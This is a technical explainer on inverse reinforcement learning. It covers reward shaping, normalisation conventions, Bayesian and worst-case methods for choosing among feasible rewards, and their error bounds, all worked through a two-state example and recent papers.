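For example, suppose each action in the two-state example succeeds 90 per cent of the time and otherwise leads to the other state. Let φ be 0 in A and 1 in B. An attempt to go to B adds 0.5 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, so a failed attempt adds the same amount as a successful move to A. The averages are 0.45 for "go to B" and 0.05 for "go to A". With an accurate model, the learner gets this difference of 0.4 every time, without having to average over many attempts.

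If φ is the expert's value function, f is the log-policy reward. Zhan and colleagues expect f to approach this form during training, and they describe the form as resembling the advantage function. The method's target when learning from demonstrations is therefore the most immediately useful reward in the plane.

They tested it on simulated robots, with random noise of standard deviation 0.5 added to the interaction with the environment. The baselines were adversarial IRL and two imitation methods that also use a classifier, GAIL and DAC. With ten expert demonstrations, the best average scores on the three harder tasks were:

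| Robot | Expert | GAIL | Adversarial IRL | DAC | With dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,786 | 1,267 | 2,092 | 1,000 | 2,408 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,567 | 369 | 464 | 10 | 889 |
| Walker2d | 3,109 | 1,263 | 1,171 | 101 | 2,509 |

GAIL and adversarial IRL had ten times as many training steps as the other two. The new method had little advantage without noise and with 1,000 demonstrations. It scored 6,510 on HalfCheetah, compared with 10,102 for DAC, and Zhan and colleagues suggest that errors in the learned model caused the lower score.

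These scores do not isolate the effect of the shaping, because the method also uses its model to generate artificial experience for the learning agent. Zhan and colleagues found that both parts contributed, and that the artificial experience was crucial in reducing the number of real steps needed.

Shaping also guarantees the same optimal policy only if the model is accurate, because an average taken with the wrong transition probabilities is not a true shaping term. The resulting error in the reward is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the product of the number of states, the model's error and the largest possible reward. With 49 states and a discount factor of 0.95, this bound exceeds the largest possible reward once the model's error passes about 0.001. The bound gives no guarantee for the robots, which have infinitely many states.

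Because the formula contains the dynamics explicitly, the reward can be transferred by inserting a model of the new environment if training has split f correctly into R and φ. With R = (0, 0, 1, 1) and the expert's values as φ, recomputing f after the two actions swap effects gives the right prediction. But R = log π with φ = 0 gives the same f in the original environment and the wrong prediction after the swap. Nothing in the demonstrations favours the first split, because R may depend on the action and the classifier's output depends on R and φ only through f.

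### From designing a reward to inferring one

Except for the work of Zhan and colleagues, these are methods for designing rewards, and the designer starts with information that an observer of an expert lacks. The 2021 score compares each gap with the full loss from a mistake under the original reward. An observer doesn't know that loss if the expert is exactly optimal. If the expert randomises, the observer can work out the loss from the expert's choices, but can then also write down the log-policy reward without a search.

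Shaping a reward does not change the optimal policy. So if the aim is to train another agent in the same environment, any shaped version of the right reward leads to the same behaviour, and it makes sense to pick an informative one that saves training time. The rewards that Metelli and colleagues built from advantages sped up learning in this way.

Treating the most informative reward as the expert's own would require some reason to think that the expert's reward was easy to learn from. We might have such a reason if the expert were a robot whose designers had shaped its reward, or a dog that had received a treat for every correct turn. In general, though, the evidence suggests that an expert's reward is not easy to learn from. Devidze and colleagues note that many natural tasks have sparse rewards tied to a goal, and they developed their method because such rewards are slow to learn from.

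An observer can still use both kinds of reward by inferring the expert's reward on other grounds and then shaping it for the learner. The observer should keep the unshaped reward, (0, 0, 1, 1), to compute new shaping terms if the environment changes, because they cannot recover that reward from log π alone.

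## Fixing the reward by a normalisation

Since log π alone does not determine the expert's reward, a researcher who needs a single answer can adopt a convention, called a normalisation. This is a set of extra equations that the reward must satisfy, with enough of them to leave one point in the plane of feasible rewards. The convention is at least explicit, so a reader can judge whether it is reasonable.

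### Which equations are enough

The behaviour of a randomising expert leaves one free number per state, so with n states the researcher needs at least n equations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives a general condition for linear equations. At temperature 1, every feasible reward has the form

r = log π + (E − γP)v,

where the columns of E − γP generate the shaping terms, as in the rank condition, and v is any function of the state. Suppose the researcher requires Nr = g, where N has one row per equation and g lists the required values. Substituting for r gives

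N(E − γP)v = g − N log π.

Only v is unknown. The system has at most one solution if N(E − γP) maps no non-zero v to zero, and at least one if the right-hand side is a linear combination of the matrix's columns. With exactly n equations, the first condition makes the matrix invertible, so the second holds for any g.

In the two-state example, the feasible rewards are (0.5a, a − 0.5b, 1 − 0.5a + b, 1 + 0.5b). Requiring both rewards in A to be zero gives a = b = 0, and so recovers the true reward, (0, 0, 1, 1). Requiring both rewards in B to be zero instead gives (−1, −1, 0, 0), which is the true reward with the constant 1 subtracted from every entry.

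An equation doesn't help select a reward if it constrains only a quantity that the behaviour already determines. Under every reward in the plane, going from A to B and back earns 0.5 more than spending both steps in A. Requiring this difference to be 0.5 adds no information, and requiring it to be 1 rules out every reward in the plane.

### A known reward for one action

Economists, as mentioned earlier, usually fix the payoff of one reference action in advance. If a_s is this action in state s, called the anchor action, the convention is

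r(s, a_s) = g(s).

The anchor is typically doing nothing or not buying, with a reward of zero. Kang shows how the other rewards follow. At the anchor action, the formula for the feasible set becomes an equation for the values alone:

V(s) = g(s) − log π(a_s|s) + γE[V(s′) | s, a_s].

These are the values for an agent that always takes the anchor action and receives g(s) − log π(a_s|s) on each step. Solving this linear system and putting V back into the formula gives the reward of every action.

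If the anchor is "go to A", with a reward of zero, both states have a value of 0.974/0.5 ≈ 1.948 and the reward is (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5), which belongs to the agent who enjoys the walk. If the anchor is staying put, the reward is (0, 1, −1, 0), which belongs to an agent who would rather be in A and likes going to B. No anchor with a reward of zero gives the true reward, because it would put a zero in every state and the true reward has no zero in B. A researcher who knew that "go to A" has a reward of 0 in A and 1 in B would recover the true reward exactly.

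A zero anchor therefore assumes that doing nothing is equally good in every state. In a medical study where "no treatment" is the anchor, an untreated day would be worth the same to a sick patient as to a healthy one. The model could still predict when patients seek treatment, but its reward would represent their wish to be well as a liking for treatment.

Kang writes that the anchor is "a *normalization*, not a restriction", because it limits neither the behaviour nor the preferences that the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a model with the wrong anchor still fits the behaviour perfectly but may mispredict what happens when the environment changes. The anchor doesn't limit behaviour, since for any policy that gives every action some probability, there is a reward with a zero anchor that fits it, but the example supports Rawat and Rust about preferences,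 since a zero anchor excludes an expert who simply likes B.

Kang uses engine replacement in Rust's 1987 bus model as an example of an anchor, and treats the cost of a new engine as given. A researcher who knows the price in dollars still has to know how much reward a dollar is worth to the person deciding.

### A known average

The anchor is a special case of a broader convention, in which the researcher fixes the average reward in each state under some reference policy μ:

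Σ μ(a|s) r(s, a) = g(s).

If μ always takes the anchor action, this normalisation is the anchor convention. If μ chooses uniformly and g is zero, the rewards in each state add up to zero.

These equations always leave exactly one reward. For them, N(E − γP)v is v(s) minus γ times the average of v at the next state under μ, and discounting ensures that this is zero everywhere only if v is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* turns the solution into two standard statistical tasks. The first is to estimate π by classification, which means predicting the expert's action from the state. The second is to treat log π − g as if it were a reward and use regression to estimate its Q-values for an agent that follows μ:

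Q(s, a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + γE[Q(s′, a′)], with a′ drawn from μ.

The normalised reward is then

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ μ(a′|s) Q(s, a′) + g(s).

With a uniform μ and g = 0, the average of log π in the example is −0.724 in both states, so the average Q-value is −0.724/0.5 = −1.448. The Q-values are log π − 0.724, and subtracting their average gives

(−0.25, 0.25, −0.25, 0.25).

This reward is (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5) with 0.25 subtracted from each entry, so it gives the right probability of going to B, 0.622, but the convention has again selected the reward of the agent who enjoys the walk.

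The normalisation requires the average reward under μ to be zero in every state, so it could not have picked the true reward, which averages 0 in A and 1 in B. An agent following μ would expect zero reward on every step, so every state would have the same value for that agent. This is a strong assumption about any expert who is trying to reach a goal.

### The smallest reward

Researchers can also choose the feasible reward with the smallest weighted sum of squares,

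Σ w(s, a) r(s, a)².

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, use the expert's long-run frequency of each state-action pair as the weight. Although the objective is quadratic, setting its derivative to zero gives n linear equations,

(E − γP)ᵀWr = 0,

where W is the diagonal matrix of weights. The least-squares reward is therefore a linear normalisation too, and it is unique if every weight is positive.

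Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) reach equations of the same kind in *Calculus on MDPs* by an analogy with physics. They treat potential shaping as the gradient of the potential and define a matching divergence for rewards. With equal weights, the divergence at a state is the sum of the rewards on steps out of it, minus γ times the sum of the rewards on steps into it. They prove that every reward splits in exactly one way into a shaping term and a reward whose divergence is zero everywhere. All shaped versions of a reward share the same divergence-free part, which has the smallest weighted sum of squares among them. They allow rewards to depend on the next state, and stress that someone has to choose the weights.

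In the example, with equal weights, setting the derivatives with respect to a and b to zero gives

1.5a − b = 0.5  
1.5b − a = −1.5,

so a = −0.6, b = −1.4, and the reward is

(−0.3, 0.1, −0.1, 0.3).

The reward's divergence is zero in both states. The rewards on steps out of A add up to −0.2, and those on steps into A add up to −0.4, which γ halves to −0.2. For B the sums are 0.2 and 0.4. The reward also produces the right behaviour. Being in B is worth 0.2 more than being in A, or 0.1 after discounting. Adding the immediate gap of 0.4 between the actions gives 0.5, so the probability is again 0.622. Belomestny and colleagues' weights give the same reward, lowered by about 0.07 on every step.

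To compare the conventions, we can write each reward in the plane as a constant plus a weight on "in B" and a weight on "goes to B". The last column of the table applies the earlier test, in which the two actions swap effects:

| Convention | Reward | Weight on "in B" | Weight on "goes to B" | Chance of choosing "go to B" after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (true reward) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.38 |
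| "Go to A" pays zero | (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Staying put pays zero | (0, 1, −1, 0) | −1 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Zero average, uniform policy | (−0.25, 0.25, −0.25, 0.25) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Least squares, equal weights | (−0.3, 0.1, −0.1, 0.3) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.57 |

The behaviour requires half the first weight plus the second to equal 0.5. Least squares picks the pair of weights closest to zero on that line, so it divides the credit between the two motives and gives more to the one that pays immediately. With a discount factor close to 1, the division would approach half and half, but an expert who only likes B would never get full credit for it. Least squares thus assumes that rewards are small and spread out, whereas a search for the sparsest reward assumes that they are concentrated. (The least-squares reward is the feasible point nearest zero, which need not be the centroid of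 the feasible set.)

In the original environment, the choice of convention doesn't affect how policies rank, because these rewards differ only by shaping.

### Errors that can be bounded

Measuring the error in an estimated reward requires a single correct reward to compare it with. A normalisation supplies one, and both of the 2025 papers bound the error.

For a known average, the bound in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* adds the error in the estimated Q-values to the error in the estimated log π. The second error is multiplied by a factor that grows like 1/(1 − γ), because the Q-values accumulate mistakes about later steps. The whole sum is then multiplied by the square root of the largest ratio μ(a|s)/π(a|s). In the example, this ratio is 2.65 if the anchor is "go to A", 1.32 if μ is uniform, and 1 if μ is the expert's own policy. The reward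 is therefore harder to estimate when the normalisation puts most of its weight on actions that the expert rarely takes.

Under standard assumptions about the classifier and the regression, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the error from limited data shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is now the number of recorded steps. Part of this error also grows in proportion to 1/√p, where p is a lower bound on the probability of any action. Lowering that bound from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent makes this part ten times larger, so nearly deterministic experts are difficult to learn from. If the regression model cannot represent the Q-values, there is a further error that more data doesn't reduce.

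For the least-squares reward, the analysis by Belomestny and colleagues avoids the factor 1/(1 − γ) if the transition probabilities and the expert's long-run frequencies are known. Finding the smallest reward is an orthogonal projection, which cannot increase distances, so the error in the reward is no larger than the error in log π. If a model with a fixed number of parameters can represent the expert's policy, the squared error falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the length of the recorded trajectory. A trajectory of a given length provides less information if the expert's state depends on its starting state for many steps.

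When all one knows is that the Q-values vary smoothly with d continuous state variables, the squared error falls like

N^(−2β/(2β + d)),

where β measures the smoothness. With β = 2, halving the squared error takes about 2.4 times as much data for one state variable and 11 times as much for ten. Belomestny and colleagues also prove that no estimator can improve on this dependence on N in the worst case, for a closely related target in which the shaping function is fixed in advance.

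In practice the observer also has to learn the transition probabilities. Belomestny and colleagues give an algorithm that learns them from a second trajectory, but part of its error bound contains 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which is 10,000 when the discount factor γ is 0.9. Their results are theoretical, and they report no simulations to show whether errors grow that fast.

### Simulations with a correct anchor

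The method that combines classification and regression, GenPQR, does come with simulations. The comparison is with DeepPQR, a neural-network method that Geng and colleagues published in 2020. DeepPQR learns the value of the anchor action only from the steps on which the expert took it, while GenPQR uses every step. The simulated expert has five actions, its state consists of five continuous variables, and the discount factor is 0.9. Both methods started from the same estimated policy. These are the mean squared errors of the rewards, averaged over 100 runs:

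| Trajectories of ten steps | Share of steps with the anchor action | DeepPQR | GenPQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

GenPQR's advantage over DeepPQR is small when anchor actions are plentiful and grows as they become scarcer. With 40 actions and 2,500 trajectories, the expert took the anchor action only about 800 times. DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

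Another comparison, with 1,000 trajectories, used log π as one of the rewards. The error was 3.40 for log π, 0.63 for GenPQR and 0.79 for DeepPQR. But all three used the same estimated policy, so they predicted new behaviour equally well.

The anchor action's true reward was zero in all these simulations, so they show how well a method finds the normalised reward when the convention is true, but cannot show whether a convention is true of a real expert.

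### Comparing studies

Suppose one laboratory reports the reward (0, 0, 1, 1) for the two-state expert and another reports (1, 2, 0, 1). After both remove the divergence, they have the same reward. Jenner and colleagues propose using their convention this way to measure the distance between rewards without counting differences due to shaping. Changing conventions does not require repeating the inference, because any feasible reward gives log π, and the new convention's equations then give the new reward.

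This works within one environment. Suppose a second group studies the same expert in an environment where each action succeeds only 90 per cent of the time and otherwise leads to the other state. The expert still gets a reward of 1 for each step in B, but the log-odds of going to B fall to 0.4. The least-squares weight on "in B" is now 0.14 instead of 0.2, and a reader comparing the two studies would wrongly conclude that the expert liked B less in the second.

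### When the convention is a measurement

Belomestny and colleagues describe their reward as a canonical representative of the rewards compatible with the behaviour, and do not claim that the least-squares step removes the ambiguity by itself. Nor does any convention whose numbers the researcher chose, since the behaviour fits the other candidate rewards equally well.

If g comes from data, however, the normalisation can recover the actual reward. Suppose one set of hospital records shows how well patients fared in each condition but not which treatments they received, and another shows the treatments but not the results. If the same doctors treated the patients in both sets, the first gives the average reward in each state under the doctors' policy, and the second gives the policy. Together they determine the reward of every treatment in every condition. In the two-state example, the averages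 would be 0 in A and 1 in B, and using them as g with μ = π returns (0, 0, 1, 1).

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* tests this idea on a simulated expert with 20 actions. GenPQR was about as accurate with 100 trajectories of outcomes as it was with the correct zero anchor. With 5,000, its mean squared error fell to 0.21, compared with 0.44 for the anchor version and 2.25 for DeepPQR. The recorded outcome in the simulation was the expert's reward plus noise. Hospital records would have to meet the same condition, and survival figures would not if the doctors also cared about pain.

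## Averaging over the possible rewards, or planning for the worst of them

The rules so far select a reward by its own properties, such as how small or sparse it is. Another approach is to keep every reward in the feasible set and consider how much an agent would lose by acting on the wrong one.

Consider the two-state example after the two actions swap effects. Suppose the observer uses the features "in B" and "goes to B", where the second means choosing the action with that label. If the weight on "in B" is t, the weight on "goes to B" must be 0.5 − 0.5t to fit the expert's behaviour. The expert who likes B has t = 1, and the agent who enjoys the walk has t = 0.

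A planner now starts in A and gets no bonus for randomness. If it always chooses "go to A", it moves to B and stays there, for a total reward of t. If it always chooses "go to B", it stays in A and collects 1 − t. These are its losses compared with the best policy for each reward:

| Policy after the swap | Loss if t = 1 | Loss if t = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Always "go to A" | 0 | 1 |
| Always "go to B" | 1 | 0 |
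| Toss a coin at every step | 0.5 | 0.5 |

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) sorts existing methods by how they would handle such a choice. "Best-case" methods take any feasible reward and plan with it, so here they lose either 0 or 1. "Worst-case" methods minimise the largest possible loss, so they toss the coin. "On-average" methods give each feasible reward a weight and minimise the expected loss. If t = 1 has a probability of 0.9, always choosing "go to A" has an expected loss of only 0.1.

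### Why an average needs only one reward

To minimise the average loss over a set of rewards, even an infinite one, a planner only needs to find the best policy for the average reward. A policy's return is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of its discounted visits to each pair multiplied by the reward there. The return is therefore linear in the reward, so a policy's average return over many rewards equals its return under the average reward. The loss also includes the best possible return under each reward, but that does not depend on which policy the planner chooses. If all the rewards have equal weight, the average reward is the centroid of the set.

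With a probability of 0.9 on t = 1 and 0.1 on t = 0, the average reward has t = 0.9. Under this reward, "go to A" totals 0.9 and "go to B" totals 0.1. The average gives the right plan but does not show the risk. If t is known to be 0.9, choosing "go to A" loses nothing, but if 0.9 is only an average over 1 and 0, the same choice has a 10 per cent chance of losing 1.

The idea comes from Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007. The observer starts with a prior, a probability distribution over rewards, and multiplies it by the probability of the recorded behaviour under each reward. The rescaled product is the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir assume a Boltzmann-rational expert, who makes random errors. The posterior rarely has a simple formula, so they approximate its mean by averaging many rewards drawn at random from it.

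More data usually makes a prior matter less, but demonstrations cannot change the relative weights of rewards that explain them equally well. If the prior makes t = 1 nine times as likely as t = 0, the posterior will too, even after a million demonstrations.

### A uniform prior over rewards

Without other information, it seems natural to use a uniform prior, which treats all reward functions as equally likely, but this requires a bounded set. Over an unbounded set, the total probability would be infinite. Ramachandran and Amir proposed a uniform prior over a box, with every reward value between −1 and 1.

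Lazzati and Metelli show that this prior favours some policies over others. Their example has two states with two actions each. In the first state, one action stays there and the other leads to the second state. In the second state, both actions stay there. There are four deterministic policies, so a neutral prior would make each optimal with probability 1/4. With a discount factor close to 1, each of the two policies that stay in the first state is optimal with probability only 1/6.

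The box also favours some policies over others in our two-state example. If the expert is exactly optimal, "always go to A", "always go to B" and "always switch" each have a probability of about 29 per cent, but "always stay put" has only 14 per cent. Staying put is optimal in both states only if they are about equally good to stay in, because otherwise the expert would leave the worse one.

Lazzati and Metelli remove this bias by limiting state values and action advantages instead of rewards. For an exactly optimal expert, they also adjust the limit on values for each policy so that all deterministic policies have equal weight. For a randomising expert, all policies that give every action at least a chosen minimum probability have equal weight.

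### The average is the log-policy reward

With this prior, there is a formula for the centroid. For a randomising expert who can reach every state, the feasible rewards are λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]. The prior allows each state's value v(s) to lie anywhere between −C and C, with equal probability, so the values average zero. What remains, after dividing by λ, is

log π(a|s).

The average is therefore the log-policy reward, which has t = 0 in the example and leads to the wrong choice after the swap. For a Boltzmann-rational expert, the centroid is log π(a|s) minus the log-probability of the most likely action in that state.

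For an exactly optimal expert with k actions, the centroid, up to scale and a constant, is

- 1 for the expert's action in a state that it visits
- 0 for the other actions in that state
- 1/k for every action in a state that it never visits.

If the two-state expert starts in A and always goes to B, the centroid is (0, 1, 0, 1), which rewards choosing "go to B". If it starts in B, the observer never sees it act in A, and the centroid is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 1).

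An observer can estimate these centroids from demonstrations alone, without knowing the transition probabilities. If the expert is exactly optimal, the observer can find the centroid exactly by recording every state the expert visits. If the expert visits 100 states and reaches each in at least 10 per cent of trajectories, Lazzati and Metelli's bound guarantees with 95 per cent confidence that 76 trajectories will include them all, provided the trajectories are at least as long as the number of states. The observer needs more data if the expert randomises, because it must also estimate the expert's action probabilities.

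They illustrated the method on a 10 by 10 grid with four arrow actions and a stay action. In the new environment, each arrow moved the agent in the opposite direction, and some tests also closed off certain cells. The agents tended to return to the cells the expert had visited and repeat its actions there. They behaved much like a policy designed to match the expert's state and action frequencies as closely as possible, except that they treated all visited cells as equally important. This comparison shows that the centroid leads to a kind of imitation, but not whether the expert would have wanted that behaviour after the arrows changed.

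Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge earlier findings that the log-policy reward can fail in new environments, but defend it as the choice that minimises the average error when the observer has no further information. That average depends on their prior, which is not the only one that removes the bias. One could instead keep the box and, for each policy, multiply the weights of all the rewards that explain it by a constant. The constants could be chosen to make every policy equally likely, and they would not change the average reward for any policy. For the randomising two-state expert, the box average is about (−0.33, 0.01, −0.01, 0.33), which has t = 0.32, not 0.

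The observer has already seen the policy, so it no longer matters how likely the policy was beforehand, only how the prior distributes weight among the rewards that explain it. Under the new prior, a state's value is as likely to be negative as positive, whatever the expert does. This is a strong assumption, and an expert who keeps returning to B would seem to be evidence against it.

The prior is also unbiased only in the environment where the observer watched the expert. Lazzati and Metelli give a case in which two policies have equal weight there, but changing where one action leads makes the weights unequal. With one choice of the limits, they become 1/3 and 2/3.

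### Planning for the worst

Worst-case planning does not need a prior, but it does need a limit on the rewards. In the swapped environment, always choosing "go to B" loses 2t − 1 whenever t is above 0.5. This loss has no upper limit if t can be arbitrarily large, and neither does the loss from "go to A" if t can be arbitrarily negative. Every policy then has an infinite worst-case loss, so the criterion gives no reason to prefer one over another.

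The safest policy also depends on the limit placed on t. If t lies between 0 and 1, it is to toss a fair coin at each step. Raising the upper limit to 2 changes it to choosing "go to A" 75 per cent of the time, and the largest possible loss rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Averaging depends on the range too. A uniform prior on t from 0 to 1 has a mean of 0.5, which makes the two actions equally good, while one from 0 to 2 has a mean of 1 and favours "go to A".

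Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general method for planning for the worst case. The researcher first states how they will use the reward by specifying the possible outputs, such as policies or numerical predictions, and the loss from each output under each possible reward. Evidence of any kind, such as a demonstration or a comparison, rules out some rewards. The method then picks the output whose largest loss over the remaining rewards is smallest.

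They call this smallest worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the evidence for that use. It measures how much harm the ambiguity could do. If it is close to zero, the researcher can go ahead even though many rewards still fit the evidence. If it is large, they must gather more evidence or accept a weaker guarantee. Skalse and colleagues had asked only whether the remaining rewards were equivalent for the intended use, a test that treats harmless and disastrous differences alike.

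The method can also output a reward, picking the one whose greatest distance from any feasible reward is smallest, under a distance measure the researcher chooses. This reward may lie outside the feasible set, in which case it cannot explain the behaviour.

Finding the worst reward is hard in general. When the output is a policy, the loss is a convex function of the reward, and maximising a convex function can mean searching through many local maxima. Lazzati and Metelli therefore designed their algorithm, Rob-ReL, for an easier question: by how much does someone prefer one policy to another? The answer is a difference between two returns, which is linear in the reward. The algorithm works as follows:

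1. Estimate from recorded trajectories how often each policy visits each state-action pair. Where the evidence includes demonstrations, explore the environment to estimate its transition probabilities.
2. Find the smallest and largest differences in return, m and M, that any feasible reward allows. Each search alternates between adjusting the reward and adjusting the penalties for contradicting the evidence.
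3. Report the midpoint, (M + m)/2, as the answer and half the width, (M − m)/2, as the largest possible error.

In the swapped environment, with t between 0 and 1, always choosing "go to A" earns between 1 less and 1 more than always choosing "go to B". The algorithm would therefore return 0, which could be off by as much as 1.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with high probability, the error exceeds the uninformativeness by at most a chosen tolerance ε. The number of trajectories and the computing time needed grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof assumes that some reward satisfies every piece of evidence by a margin, and the method needs more data when that margin is smaller.

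One example uses a simulated person, Alice, who values a ball at 0.7, a triangle at 0.2 and a square at 0.1. The objects lie on a three-lane road, and the algorithm has to estimate how much Alice prefers always steering right to always steering left, which is truly 0.39. After one demonstration and five comparisons, the feasible differences ranged from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm estimated 0.20 with a possible error of 0.82. A method that used an arbitrary feasible reward could have been wrong by 1.64. But the range includes zero, so the evidence did not establish which policy Alice preferred, and a researcher who saw only the estimate of 0.20 would not know this.

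Lazzati and Metelli themselves say in the centroid paper that worst-case methods can be too conservative. The coin toss, for example, limits the loss to 0.5 whether t is 0 or 1, but it also guarantees that loss. If someone has good reason to give t = 1 a probability of 0.9, the expected loss from tossing the coin is five times that from choosing "go to A". Planning for the worst case is better when a large loss would be unacceptable or when no one can defend a prior.

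### Estimating the feasible set

Averages and worst cases both depend on which rewards are feasible. In 2021, Metelli and colleagues proposed estimating the whole set of feasible rewards. Algorithms can estimate this set accurately when there are few states and actions, and the number of samples they need grows at most with the square of the number of states.

In larger environments, this becomes impractical. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) proves that even when the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features, any reliable method may need at least one sample of the expert's behaviour from every state. Their follow-up, *Reward Compatibility* (2025), gives a simple proof. Imagine 1,000 states, in each of which the expert makes a single choice between two actions. The reward has one feature, whether the expert picks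 the first action, with a weight between −1 and 1. If the expert picks the first action in every state, any weight from 0 to 1 explains its behaviour. If it picks the second action in just one state, only a weight of 0 does, because the same weight applies in every state. After seeing the first action in 999 states, an observer still cannot tell which set of weights is right.

### Grading rewards by how well they fit

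The proof works because the feasible set excludes a reward that almost fits, just as it excludes one that is completely wrong. Lazzati and colleagues instead score each reward by the difference between the best possible return under that reward and the expert's return. Rewards in the feasible set score zero, and higher scores mean a worse fit. In the example with 1,000 equally likely states, a weight of 1 scores 0.001 if the expert deviates in one state, so missing that state hardly matters.

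Their example is an expert who chooses a muffin over a cake or a soup. One reward gives 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup, and another gives 1 for the cake and 0 for the other two. Neither makes the muffin the best choice, so the feasible set excludes both, but the first scores 0.01 and the second scores 1. Swapping the values of the cake and the soup in the first reward leaves its score at 0.01, since we can't infer from the expert's choice how it ranks those two.

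Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, explores the environment before it receives any rewards to test. For each reward, it uses the exploration data to estimate the best possible return and the demonstrations to estimate the expert's return. It accepts the reward if the gap between the two is below a threshold. In environments with linear structure, the amount of data needed depends on the number of features, not the number of states. For small finite environments, the 2024 paper proves that no algorithm can explore much more efficiently in the worst case. When the expert is suboptimal, the researcher specifies a range for the gap, and the score measures how far the gap under a given reward lies outside that range.

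This is a good way to check a reward that someone has already proposed, but it does not provide a way to choose between rewards that fit. The zero reward gets the best possible score, which is zero. The score also depends on the reward's scale. Dividing the second muffin reward by 100 lowers its score from 1 to 0.01 without changing the preferences it describes.

### When every demonstrator makes mistakes

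Several poor demonstrators can together reveal what a good one would do if the researcher can bound how far each falls short. In Kim and colleagues' 2026 method, the researcher declares a maximum shortfall for each demonstrator, and the method keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within its limit. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set of rewards but never enlarge it. As with a single expert, the method then picks the remaining reward that most favours the demonstrators, on average, over a poor baseline policy.

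Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees, both of which assume that the declared limits do not exclude the rewards to be recovered. First, if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost like an optimal expert and has a small declared shortfall, that expert is nearly optimal under every reward the limits allow. Second, this can also hold when no demonstrator is close to optimal, if at least one demonstrator's limit rules out each seriously wrong reward.

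They tested this on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals, some of which were useful shortcuts. In one test, each demonstrator knew about only one portal. They then measured how far an optimal expert, who knew how to use all the portals, fell short under the recovered reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum entropy IRL, it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method learned to reward the detours that most demonstrators took.

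A second experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to learn a scoring rule for arithmetic problems that required calls to five tools. Each simulated demonstrator could use only one tool correctly. The trained model had to score a correct answer above an answer with at most one wrong call. It succeeded 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with five. The maximum entropy version averaged 32 per cent, worse than guessing.

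The answer depends on the declared limits. Suppose the randomising two-state expert's randomness counts as error and the reward depends only on the state. Because the method's four rewards must add up to 1, the true reward becomes 0 in A and 0.5 in B. If discounted visits are also scaled to add up to 1 and the expert is equally likely to start in either state, its shortfall under this reward is about 0.094. With random choices as the baseline, the method returns the true reward if the researcher declares a limit of 0.1. If they declare 0.05, the method excludes the true reward and returns about 0.12 in A and 0.38 in B, which is roughly half the true difference between the states. The researcher couldn't detect this mistake from the output, because many rewards still satisfy the stricter limit.

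When the shortfalls are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking how well the learned reward performs on separate data. In this example, that check would need information about the expert's preferences beyond its behaviour, because both rewards favour B and lead to the same optimal policy.

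## Changed environments and additional demonstrations

All the rewards that explain the two-state expert predict the same behaviour as long as the environment doesn't change. Suppose someone blocks the way from A to B, so that "go to B" leaves the agent in A. Both actions still work in B.

Under the true reward, (0, 0, 1, 1), the two actions in A now lead to the same place and give the same reward, so the expert picks each half the time. Under (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5), "go to B" still gives 0.5 more reward, so the agent tries the blocked door with probability 0.622, as before. In B, the expert with the true reward now stays with probability 0.670, because it cannot return after leaving, while under the second reward the probability is still 0.622.

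With the door blocked, the choice in A depends only on the difference between the two rewards for A. The predicted probability of "go to B" is therefore 0.58 under the reward with the smallest L1 norm, 0.60 under the least-squares reward, and 0.73 under the reward obtained by assuming that staying put has zero reward.

### Shaping on transitions and shaping in a table

Suppose the second agent gets its 0.5 for arriving in B, whichever action takes it there. This makes no difference in the original environment. Once the door is blocked, the agent can't earn the 0.5 from A, so it is indifferent there, and in B it stays with probability 0.670, so it now agrees with the true expert in every state.

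The reward for arriving is the true reward plus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with a potential of 1 in B and 0 in A. This term uses the state the agent actually reaches, so the shaping terms along a path cancel whatever the transition probabilities are. The table (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5) instead stores the average of γΦ(s′) under the old probabilities. When the probabilities change, each entry is wrong by γ times the change in the average potential of the next state. For "go to B" in A, the error is 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5, because the table still rewards an arrival that no longer happens.

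Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards give the same ranking of probability distributions over trajectories with the same start exactly when they differ only by shaping on transitions and multiplication by a positive number. Such changes therefore leave the ranking of policies unchanged in any environment with the same discount factor.

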